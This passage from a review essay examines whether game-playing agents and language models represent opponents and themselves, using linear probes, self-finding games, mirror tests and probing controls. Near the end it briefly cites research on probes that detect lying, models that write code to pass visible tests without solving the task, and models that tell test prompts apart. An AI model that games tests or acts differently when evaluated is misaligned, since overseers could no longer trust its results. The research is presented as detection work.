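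Mohan recorded 256 of the network's activations at each of its decisions in 6,000 games and trained a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The baseline was a card counter that gave equal probability to every card not in the network's hand or among the discards.

| Method | AUC | Share of the opponent's hand among the 13 cards rated likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
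| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The probe beats the card counter by 3.4 points in AUC and 9.9 points in recall, which Mohan takes as a sign that the network implicitly models the opponent's hand. But the network's input explicitly lists the cards the opponent has picked up from the face-up pile, and the card counter doesn't use this information. Any of those cards that the opponent hasn't since discarded must be in the opponent's hand.

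A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A recall of 37.3 per cent is about what a card counter would get with 35 cards unaccounted for, 13 of them in the opponent's hand. If $k$ of the 13 are known from pick-ups, a player who names those and guesses the rest will on average name

$$k + \frac{(13-k)^2}{35-k}$$

of the opponent's cards. With $k = 0$ this is 4.8 cards, or 37 per cent of the hand, and with $k = 3$ it is 6.1 cards, or 47 per cent. Three remembered pick-ups would therefore be enough to explain the whole gain in recall. Mohan doesn't report how many such cards the opponents typically held, or how well a probe on the raw input would do.

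*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It compares probes on language models playing strategic games with a linear predictor given only the game's observable features, such as the payoffs and the history of play. The predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, because the history shows how often the opponent has chosen each action. The paper also used probes for the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. A weighted sum of the observable features can't produce either of these, so the paper treats the probe's success there as better evidence that the model computes something itself.

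### A partner's state, learned from messages

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that could cooperate only by exchanging symbols that initially had no meaning. In each ten-step episode, each agent has a private state with one of three values. It receives its own state only at the first step and never receives its partner's. At every step it sends one of six symbols or stays silent, and takes two actions, one of which depends on its own state and the other on its partner's.

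Linear probes on the hidden state recovered the agent's own state with an accuracy of 1.000 at every step. For the partner's state, accuracy was at chance (0.334) at the first step and reached 0.999 by the third, after two exchanges of messages. This difference follows from the design. The agent receives its own state directly and has to remember it, while information about its partner's state arrives later. Once both are available, the probes recover them equally well. The two states may be represented only as stored values that feed into different actions.

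Wu and Xiao also paired agents with copies of themselves, which is more informative about self-modelling. Communication raised the average accuracy of the two actions by 28.8 percentage points between training partners, but by only about 4 points between an agent and its copy, and in several runs not at all. The two agents in a training pair have separate weights, and each develops its own code. Each learns to send messages in its own code and read messages in its partner's, so it misreads messages from its copy.

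A's weights contain everything needed to interpret the copy's messages, since the same weights generate them. But A never learned to use that information to read them. Sharing weights with another player evidently doesn't enable a network to understand that player's messages.

Training can, however, teach a network to pick out its own output. In one variant, each agent received both agents' latest symbols in random order, without labels showing which was its own. Symbols were sometimes corrupted on the way, so an agent could benefit from noticing an error and resending its message. When Wu and Xiao changed the agent's own symbol in what it received, the agent became 23.5 percentage points more likely to send something at the next step, compared with 7.0 points when they changed the partner's symbol. The network must therefore retain something about what it meant to send. In a control version,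 the feedback came from a different episode, and the agents learned to ignore it.

### Models that designers build in

The probes described so far tested whether agents had learned models of other players without being designed to. Some agents are designed to have such models, so finding one inside them would not show that ordinary training produces it.

In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) gave an agent a second network that processes statistics about the opponent's past behaviour, such as how often it approaches the agent or takes the ball away. They tested this on a small grid version of football, against a scripted opponent that was randomly set to attack or defend before each game. Against the attacking opponent, an ordinary agent averaged a reward of 0.811, while one with the additional network averaged 0.875, close to the 0.897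 of an agent trained only against attackers. Against the defending opponent, the ordinary agent and the one with the additional network did about equally well. The additional network helps the agent adapt to different opponents, but it doesn't represent any of them as similar to the agent.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built that resemblance in. Their agent uses one network $f$, with weights $\theta$, in two ways:

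$$f(s_{\text{self}},\ z_{\text{self}},\ \tilde z_{\text{other}};\ \theta) \qquad\qquad f(s_{\text{other}},\ \tilde z_{\text{other}},\ z_{\text{self}};\ \theta)$$

On the left, the network chooses the agent's action from the situation $s$, the agent's own goal $z_{\text{self}}$ and an estimate $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ of the other player's goal. On the right, the two players have swapped places, so the network outputs what the agent would do in the other's position. After each move by the other player, the agent adjusts $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ to make that move more likely.

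In one test game, two players collect coins of three colours. Each has a secret target colour, and both gain from coins of either target colour but lose from coins of the third. Agents built in this way learned to collect their partner's colour more often than the third. Agents trained only to predict their partner's next action were right about half the time, but never learned to distinguish the partner's colour from the third. Across three games, Raileanu and colleagues' agents settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

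An agent like this would pass a simple test of whether it represents another player as acting like itself, because changing its weights changes its forecasts of the other player to match. But it would pass with every player it met, including ones that behave nothing like it, because the designers built the assumption of similarity into their procedure. The network didn't learn it about a particular player. Raileanu and colleagues leave players who differ from the agent to future work.

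In *Artificial Agents Learn Flexible Visual Representations by Playing a Hiding Game* (2019), Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues also built in the modelling of another player, requiring their agent to judge hiding places for an object by simulating the seeker's search. Their linear probes tested for other things, mostly facts about objects and space, such as whether an object is inside a container or behind it. *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (2019) compares two built-in predictors of an opponent, one that learns from the opponent's observed behaviour and one that learns from the opponent's rewards.

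An agent may ignore a model of its opponent even when one is built in. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, study agents that race an opponent for food on a map they can only partly see. A separate network predicts where the opponent is heading and passes its prediction to the agent as a heat map. When the two networks trained together from scratch, the early predictions were noise, so the agent learned to ignore the heat map and rarely learned to use it later. Training the predictor first solved this. The heat map still gave no advantage against an opponent that chased the agent, since that opponent was always heading for the agent itself.

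### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose a mathematical theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents use one model to predict both their observations and their own actions, whereas the model an ordinary planning agent uses predicts what would follow from an action but not which action the agent will take. They start out uncertain about which policy they have and learn about it partly from their own actions.

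This allows an agent's beliefs about itself to bear on its beliefs about others. Let $w(\pi)$ be the probability the agent gives to having policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ the probability it gives to being in environment $\nu$, which includes the other players. If $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the probability of both together, then

$$S = \log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

measures how strongly the agent links the two. $S$ is zero if the agent treats them as independent. It is positive for a combination that the agent considers likelier than independence would imply, for example one in which another player runs the same program as the agent.

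The link can change what the agent should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes the other player will match its choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7, and for an exact copy $q$ is 1. If the agent instead treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better.

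Evidential decision theory uses one's own choice as evidence about another player in this way. The more orthodox causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, and recommends defecting even against a copy of oneself.

Meulemans and colleagues fully describe what it would mean for an agent to represent another player as like itself, and they show that this can affect behaviour, but they don't report a trained network that does it. Their ideal agents can't be computed, and these agents are guaranteed to predict one another accurately only if they all use the same idealised oracle. The researchers note that language models have a similar general form, since they predict both observations and actions, but leave open how closely such networks could approximate the theory.

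### The self-play argument

Self-play looks like a setting in which ordinary training might produce such a model without anyone designing it. An argument that self-play produces self-models could go like this:

1. The opponent has the same weights as the agent.
2. Training rewards the agent for predicting its opponent well.
3. Therefore, training rewards the agent for modelling itself.

The first premise often holds only approximately, because the opponent may be a past version of the agent, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *BRExIt* (2022), for instance, the training procedure stores a copy of the agent after every episode and picks each new opponent at random from all the stored copies. After 1,000 episodes, the chance of meeting the latest copy is about one in a thousand. The agent therefore mostly faces older copies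 that resemble it to varying degrees, and the early ones play much worse.

The second premise confuses predicting the opponent with playing well against it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, treats the opponent as the agent's environment, and self-play as putting the agent's own algorithm in the environment's place. He and colleagues show why an agent can learn from such an environment without modelling the opponent separately. Suppose that the opponent chooses action $o$ in situation $s$ with a fixed probability $\pi^o(o|s)$. The chance that the agent's action $a$ leads to situation $s'$ is then

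$$T(s'|s,a) = \sum_o \pi^o(o|s)\;T(s'|s,a,o)$$

The agent can learn what tends to follow from its actions, which is the left-hand side, without separating out $\pi^o$. In self-play the opponent changes, and He and colleagues warn that treating a changing opponent as part of the world can slow the agent's response. But the opponent's weights usually stay fixed within a game and change only slightly between games, so an agent that learns from results can keep up.

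The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Suppose that a network learns tic-tac-toe by playing both X and O. X opens in a corner. The only reply that avoids a forced loss is the centre, but at this stage of training, the network playing O chooses an edge square 90 per cent of the time. As X, it has learned to win whenever that happens, and it draws when O takes the centre. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, the corner opening is worth

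$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

Training moves the value output towards 0.9 and makes the network open in the corner more often. The network may also come to predict the edge reply. But a stranger with the same habit would produce the same games and results, so X's games would change the weights in the same way. Training on X's games therefore does not push the network to encode that the habit is its own.

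Suppose researchers change the network's play as O so that it always takes the centre, without letting it play any more games as X. The corner opening is now worth 0. If the network uses its own policy to predict O's reply, its estimate as X should drop immediately. If it has only learned what usually follows a corner opening, the estimate should stay near 0.9 until enough games end in draws.

A better argument for self-modelling is that it would spare a network from learning the same moves twice. A network that plays both sides already has the machinery to choose O's moves, and it could reuse that machinery to anticipate O when it plays X. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" code suggests a similar kind of reuse, since it lets a single procedure find the legal moves for either colour. If the network did use the same machinery to play O and to anticipate O, its estimate for the corner opening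 would drop as soon as its play as O changed.

Training may well favour such reuse, but reuse doesn't require the network to encode that its opponent is a copy. The network would use the same machinery to predict a stranger's moves, much as the agent of Raileanu and colleagues does by design. Like Perry in the supermarket before he realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack, the network would then have accurate information about a player without encoding that the player is itself.

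### Copy or stranger

To test whether a network encodes that its opponent is a copy of itself, researchers need to compare games against a copy with games against a different player of equal strength. Otherwise a probe for "copy" might only be detecting how well the opponent plays. The network also needs to be familiar with the other player's style. A network trained only by self-play has only played copies of itself, so its activations might differ against another player simply because that player's moves are unusual.

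AlphaZero's training runs offer a natural way to do this, because some produced networks that mostly answer the Ruy Lopez with Nf6 and others produced networks that mostly answer with a6. Researchers could take one network of each kind, matched for strength, and train the Nf6 network further, with half its games against itself and half against the a6 network. They could then record its activations when it plays White and Black has just replied to the Ruy Lopez, and train a probe to predict whether Black is a copy of it or the a6 network.

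The probe would probably succeed, but so would a probe on the board alone, since the board shows which reply Black chose. For a more informative test, the researchers would retrain the agent's own play as Black so that it also prefers a6, give it no further games as White, and apply the old probe unchanged.

| Black's reply | If the activations encode "plays as the agent does" | If they encode a familiar style |
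|---|---|---|
| Nf6 | Changes from "copy" to "stranger" | Stays "copy" |
| a6 | Changes from "stranger" to "copy" | Stays "stranger" |

Retraining might also disturb the activations enough to break the probe, so the researchers would have to check that probes for unrelated facts, such as the difference in material, still work. If the answers did change as in the middle column, the researchers could test whether the network uses the information by adding the probe's "copy" direction to the activations while the agent plays a stranger. If the network does use it, the agent's forecasts of the stranger's moves should shift towards its own preferences.

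No published study appears to have run this experiment or a similar one. It is easier to compare an agent's results against copies of itself with its results against strangers, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether the agent recognizes its copies. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) reports that most of the learning algorithms it tested earned less against themselves than against others, while one, Q-learning, earned more. Two copies of an algorithm can interfere with each other, or happen to play well together, without either detecting that the other is a copy.

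Chess may also be the wrong game for such a test, because a strong player rarely needs to know who the opponent is. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can do better by cooperating with copies of itself but not with strangers. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, simulated populations in which successful strategies for this game replaced others, and used evolutionary algorithms to train new strategies to do well in such populations. Some of the trained strategies developed handshakes, which are patterns of moves that let a strategy recognise its own kind. The strategies that best resisted replacement used handshakes.

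This is recognition of copies, and training produced it because it was rewarded. But a handshake can work like a fixed password. A strategy might open with cooperate, defect, cooperate, and then keep cooperating with any player that opened the same way, including an unrelated one that happened to use the same moves. If researchers changed only the strategy's own opening moves, it would no longer recognise its copies, because it would still check for the old opening, whereas a strategy that consulted its own policy would check for the new one.

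## Behavioural tests of whether an agent can find itself

The handshakes that evolved in the repeated prisoner's dilemma let a strategy recognise a copy of itself by its moves. A more basic problem is working out which of several figures on a screen the keys control. A player can find out by pressing a key and watching what moves. This test needs no access to activations, so researchers can give the same games to people, reinforcement learning agents and language models.

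### Self-finding games

The "self-finding" games in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* directly test whether an agent can find itself. The study's 124 human players came close to optimal play, but reinforcement learning algorithms that can learn much more complex video games did not. The researchers suggest that self-orienting, their name for the skill, helps people cope with new settings. In an earlier version of the work, De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a problem that an agent has to solve continually, and as a target for engineers who want flexible agents.

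Even an optimal player may need a few extra moves to find out which figure is theirs. A small example shows how few.

### Four figures and one key press

Four identical figures stand in the corners of a 5×5 grid, with a goal on the centre square. The keys control one figure, and the other three never move. The goal is four steps from each figure, two horizontal and two vertical.

At first each figure has a probability of 1/4 of being the player's. Suppose the player presses "right". The two figures on the right are already against the wall, so only a figure on the left could move. If one does, it is the player's, and a single press has eliminated three candidates. If nothing moves, the press has eliminated the two figures on the left, and pressing "left" settles the matter. In the first case the player needs four presses in total, because the press that identified the figure also brought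 it closer to the goal. In the second case the player needs five. The average is

$$\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 5 = 4.5$$

so not knowing which figure is one's own costs only half a press.

The problem gets harder if the other figures move too. Suppose all four are on open floor, and each of the other three takes a step in a random direction whenever the player presses a key. Each has a one in four chance of matching the key by luck. The probability that all three have failed to match at least once after $n$ presses is

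$$\left(1 - 4^{-n}\right)^3$$

which is 42 per cent after one press, 82 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. The player now also has to remember which figures have already failed to match.

In the version where the other figures stand still, an agent could be trained only on games where it controls the top-left figure. Pressing right, right, down, down would then always win, so the agent would never have to work out which figure responds to its actions. If experimenters then give it control of the bottom-right figure, its first press of "right" leaves the picture unchanged. A network without memory that always picks its most likely action will therefore press "right" for the rest of the game.

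In these examples the list of candidates is given. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* models the more general problem of choosing how to represent oneself and the world. The standard mathematical model of an agent acting under uncertainty, as ordinarily interpreted, doesn't explicitly represent solving a problem from one's own perspective. The paper adds a stage to this model in which the agent settles on a representation of itself and its world, then plans with it. In two suites of "centering games", the extended model explained features of people's behaviour that alternative models missed, especially the difficulty of searching through possible representations of a problem.

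### What a policy can learn instead

Agents often rely on whatever happened to stay the same during training. *HackAtari* (2024) presents 50 variations on 16 Atari games, designed to expose such shortcuts. It describes agents trained on Pong that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This presumably works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and would fail if the opponent played differently.

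*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, focusing on changes that make the task simpler. Scores generally fell. SCoBots, a design that works with objects instead of raw pixels, had the smallest overall drop, at 20 per cent. Another design, IMPALA, still averaged above human level on the variations, so a change in the rules doesn't always cause an agent's performance to collapse.

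Neither paper was designed to test self-identification, but the same kind of shortcut would explain poor results in self-finding games. An agent could learn where its figure usually starts or what it usually looks like, as the Atari model that finds the controllable part of the screen appears to do. A score alone can't show which shortcut an agent uses. To find out, experimenters would have to change the figures' positions, their appearance and which figure the agent controls, one at a time.

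### Is the algorithm or the training at fault?

Self-identification may add very little to the reward a reinforcement learning agent collects. Suppose the only reward in the corner game is 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. An agent that takes 10 presses instead of 4.5 loses only about 5 per cent of its discounted reward. Its move count is far from optimal, but the reward gives it little incentive to improve. Longer training or a larger penalty per step could therefore change the result without any change to the algorithm.

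Memory also matters, but how much depends on the game. When the other figures stand still, an agent without memory can press left or right at random until something moves, which takes two presses on average. The picture then shows which figure has left its corner, and the agent needs three more presses to reach the goal. The total averages five presses, compared with 4.5 for the best player with memory. But when the other figures move at random and all four look alike, no single picture contains any clue to which one the agent controls. An agent that receives only the current picture would then fail because of its design, however long it trained. A fair test of a learning algorithm would therefore give the network memory and access to its own last action.

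Whether an agent can find itself probably depends most on its training distribution. *Meta-learning* trains an agent across many related tasks so that it learns new ones faster. If the agent's figure differed from game to game in position, colour and behaviour, the agent could find it in every game only by acting and seeing what responds. Agents trained on very large collections of three-dimensional games do experiment by trial and error in unfamiliar ones, but they see from their own figure's position, so they don't have to find it on a screen. It would be more relevant to train reinforcement learning agents across many games in which they must find their own figure, then test them on new ones, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

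Work on robots shows that networks can learn this skill when training requires it. In *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), a humanoid robot learned to predict the sensations its movements would cause. Its estimate of the probability that it was observing itself rose when a prediction was accurate and fell when one failed. The method works like the key press, but it combines evidence from many movements.

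*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) includes a simulated test in which two identical humanoids share a scene, so a network can't use appearance to tell them apart. The network receives readings of one robot's body state and images of the scene. Without labels showing which body the readings come from, it learns to match each reading to the image from the same moment rather than to images from other moments. After training on these scenes, the network's encoding of the readings was consistently closer to its encoding of that robot's outline than to its encoding of the other robot's outline. Because the network was trained to match readings with images rather than to earn reward, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find the same solution.

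*Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models* (2018) makes a bolder claim on weaker evidence. Its agent has a predictive model shared between ordinary Pong and a mirrored version. The paper argues that an agent that can predict the mirrored game can tell its own paddle from the opponent's, and calls this self-awareness. But if the mirroring is the same in every game, the model can learn during training which paddle responds to the agent's actions and never have to find out during play, like the agent that always starts in the top-left corner.

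### Language models in unfamiliar games

A 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, gave language models a grid world in which they had to reach a goal without being told which entity they controlled. People solve this task by first working out which entity is theirs and then navigating. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same with near-optimal efficiency. o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, lacked this ability, but o3, another reasoning model, had it. The researchers attribute o3's success to more advanced training methods, such as training a model to backtrack. That explanation is a guess, because it rests on only these three models. o4-mini is also smaller than o3, which alone might explain the difference.

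GPT-4o's result shows that an agent can identify itself in a game it wasn't trained on. GPT-4o may have learned from text the idea of testing which object responds to a command.

*Reason to Play* tested newer models on games in which players received only coloured objects and had to work out the rules, including which object was theirs. Eight reasoning models solved between 11 and 65 per cent of the levels, compared with 75 per cent for people and 28 per cent for a standard deep reinforcement learning agent. That agent trained separately on each level, so it could learn by repetition which object it controlled, and its failures may have had other causes. The language models' prompt also contained general hints about discovering rules. Solve rates therefore can't separate self-identification from the other skills the games require, although some of the models' written reasoning shows them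 identifying their own object.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a larger collection of games in which nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the actions do. Players receive a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Language models learn only three things from the standard prompt: that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and how to submit a move. In March 2026 the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. By October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) described the public games as saturated by language models with well-designed *harnesses*, the software that gives a model memory and tools.

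One of these harnesses, *Schema* (2026), shows how an agent can misidentify itself. It has a model write a program that simulates the game, and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. In one game, the player moves pieces and mirror lines until the reflected shapes match a target. When the researchers turned the check off, the model revised how its program identified the active piece, the one the model controlled. The revision improved predictions on the current level, but the program's agreement with the full history fell from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. With the check on, the final program reproduced 99.6 per cent of the history.

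Another of the games contains a grey clone that replays the player's moves. One person whom Liu and colleagues recorded thinking aloud first described the clone simply as following them. A clone like this makes self-identification harder than randomly moving figures do, because its movements depend on the player's actions. A player who keeps pressing the same key might see both figures move the same way, and would need to change keys to find out which one responds immediately.

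Finding out also has a price. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions people need for a level by the number the agent uses, and squares the result. An agent that spends two extra presses on a ten-action level scores

$$\left(\frac{10}{12}\right)^2 \approx 69\%$$

for that level. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a Qwen model on these games, points out this cost of exploratory actions. According to its subtitle, the model "states the rules but skips the test". A model with that habit might name the figure it controls without ever pressing a key to check.

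### Picking out one's own reflection

Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process both images and text in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. Each model controls a body in a simulated room and has to walk to a cube of the same colour as that body. The model's first-person view never shows the body's colour directly, and a mirror is usually the only way to learn it. In one version, one to six other agents also appear in the mirror, and the model has to find the reflection that moves when it moves. The table shows how often five of the models chose the right cube.

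| Model | Mirror, no other agents | No mirror | Mirror and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 71% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of around 10 percentage points. Qwen's results are the most convincing, since it did well with a mirror, even among other agents, and badly without one. Claude's 67 per cent is harder to interpret because it also chose the right cube about half the time without a mirror, when it could not see its own colour. Gemini did better with other agents in the room than alone, which is odd if other agents make the task harder.

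A model may also pass the test despite picking the wrong reflection. Some of the other agents may have the same colour as the model's own body, so the wrong reflection can still lead it to the right cube. Giving every agent a different colour would fix this.

Identification from evidence was also easy to override. When Ziliotto and colleagues gave the models a false statement about their own colour, Claude's success rate with the mirror fell from 90 to 14 per cent, although it had looked in the mirror every time. Using a stated fact about oneself is a different skill from working it out, and most agents in interpretability studies only need the first. In the mazes that Arghal and colleagues used, for example, the prompt includes a legend in which "A" marks the agent's current position.

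### Where a figure is, and whose it is

An agent whose figure always starts in the top-left corner could encode that figure's position perfectly and still be unable to find itself. A probe trained on its activations might recover the coordinates every time, but the agent may be tracking the figure that started top left rather than the figure it controls. In that case, if experimenters gave it control of another figure, its activations would presumably still encode the old figure's position.

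Success in a self-finding game doesn't establish what the agent represents, either. The memoryless agent that pressed left or right at random found its figure with a simple rule, steering whatever had left its corner. Even an agent that tracks the candidates could represent which figure responds to the keys as an ordinary fact about the game, like which door is unlocked.

Running a probe during a self-finding game would be more informative than either test alone. When the other three figures move at random, an ideal observer that remembers every key press and movement can identify the right figure 25 per cent of the time before the first press, 68 per cent after one and 91 per cent after two. A probe trained only on the current picture would stay at 25 per cent. If the accuracy of a probe on the agent's hidden state rose from 25 per cent towards the ideal observer's scores, the agent would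 be combining its actions with their effects to work out which figure it controls. If that probe stayed near 25 per cent while another recovered all four figures' positions, the agent would be tracking every figure without linearly encoding which one is its own.

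## What probing can and cannot rule out

If a probe identified the figure an agent controls in a self-finding game, researchers would still have to check that the agent itself encodes this information, because a probe is also a trained model and can learn things the agent doesn't encode. If the probe failed, the agent might still encode the information in a part of the network the probe didn't cover, or in a form it couldn't decode. Both problems are worse for training awareness, because the interesting claim there is that the agent doesn't represent it.

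### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known check on a probe's own contribution comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of a language model called ELMo. They then invented a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always be 12 and "ran" always 31. A probe can get these labels right in new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its number. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

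$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary labels for most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar and not just word identity. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

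A random-label control can measure how well a probe memorises because each input keeps the same label whenever it recurs. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as a control for AlphaZero, but drew a new number for each position. No probe can predict a random number for a position it wasn't trained on, so this control was bound to score about zero on held-out data, however well the probe could memorise. A closer chess equivalent of the fixed-label control would give each arrangement of pawns its own random label, since the same arrangements recur in many positions.

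*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences. Board positions present the same difficulty, so Lovering and colleagues scrambled the cells of their Hex boards instead.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real linguistic tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solver only memorises. A probe that is bad at memorising could therefore look selective while still doing some of the grammatical analysis itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the property is easy to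 extract from the activations, the message is short.

More recent work designs controls around the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them in. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state was. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same point in the reasoning. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

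The same control would suit OpenAI Five. Towers presumably fall more often late in a game, so a decoder could predict attacks on them partly from the elapsed time. Shuffling the labels among moments from the same minute of different games would show how much the predictions depend on information other than time.

Researchers can also vary the size of the probe, as Arghal and colleagues did when they decoded a language model's next ten moves through a maze. They reasoned that if the probe were solving the maze itself, a larger probe should do better. After the model had finished reasoning, a two-layer probe did best, predicting the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, and a four-layer probe did worse. This is some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the maze, but with only 3,000 training examples the larger probe may have overfitted. Their baseline for longer sequences is also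 too low, because it treats every move as an independent guess among four, while an agent in a corridor usually keeps going in the same direction.

### Inputs and confounders

A probe can be highly selective even when the agent's network has contributed nothing. For example, a probe on AlphaZero's raw input could count a side's pieces accurately but could not memorise random labels for whole positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, therefore goes too far for game agents when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

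So selectivity doesn't replace comparisons with the raw input and with an untrained network. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information even from the features of random networks, as they did in Atari.

None of these controls helps if two properties always occur together in the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case in probes meant to detect lying by language models. Researchers fit the probe on examples where the model should answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the answer the task calls for, so the data don't determine which of the two the probe has learned. Researchers then apply the probe to tasks that call for a false answer. On yes-or-no questions, a probe that tracks the required answer will score below chance, and the model may seem to have stopped representing the truth even if its activations still encode it.

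To fix this, the researchers need examples in which the two properties don't occur together, not more data of the same kind. Similarly, they would need an agent to change sides to find out whether its code for "own" represents the side it is playing or a particular colour.

### Decodable but not used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is available. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information that probes can find in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, to test whether the model uses it. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing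 removed, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

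Probes detected the start of a phrase far better than the baseline, yet deleting this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much deleting the property hurt performance. The best evidence that the model uses a property is for detailed parts of speech, where deleting the property did much more damage than random deletion. Deleting grammatical relations removed 738 of the model's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

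These experiments deleted information just before the model's output. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use the starts of phrases in earlier layers and no longer need them by then. A harmless deletion therefore shows only that the later computation doesn't need the information in linear form.

A network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property. If a probe recovered some fact about training from a game agent, that wouldn't show that training had favoured encoding it.

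For agents, editing the represented Sokoban plans and Othello board gives stronger evidence than probing alone, because behaviour changed to match the edits. Safety researchers now also distinguish what a probe can decode from what affects behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes on language models instructed to answer falsely and on models that write code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

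### What a failed probe leaves open

A model may use information that a probe can't detect better than chance, because the probe may be unable to decode it. Linear probes for black and white missed the Othello board that nonlinear probes found, and on the maze-solving language model, a linear probe was about half as accurate as a small neural network. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information in the first place, but that would be true only of a probe that could decode any representation.

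Penalties on a probe's weights can also make it miss information that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active at the square of the opponent's queen whenever the agent can capture it. Queens are easier to capture on some squares, so a penalised probe may keep its weights for the squares where captures are most common and drop the rest. It would then miss many possible captures, even though the channel represents all of them.

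A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads and where in the input it reads. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones in six models. In one of them, activations at the last word of the prompt gave an AUC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance after that. Averaging over all the words separated the prompts in the middle layers too. Probing only the last word in those layers would have missed the signal.

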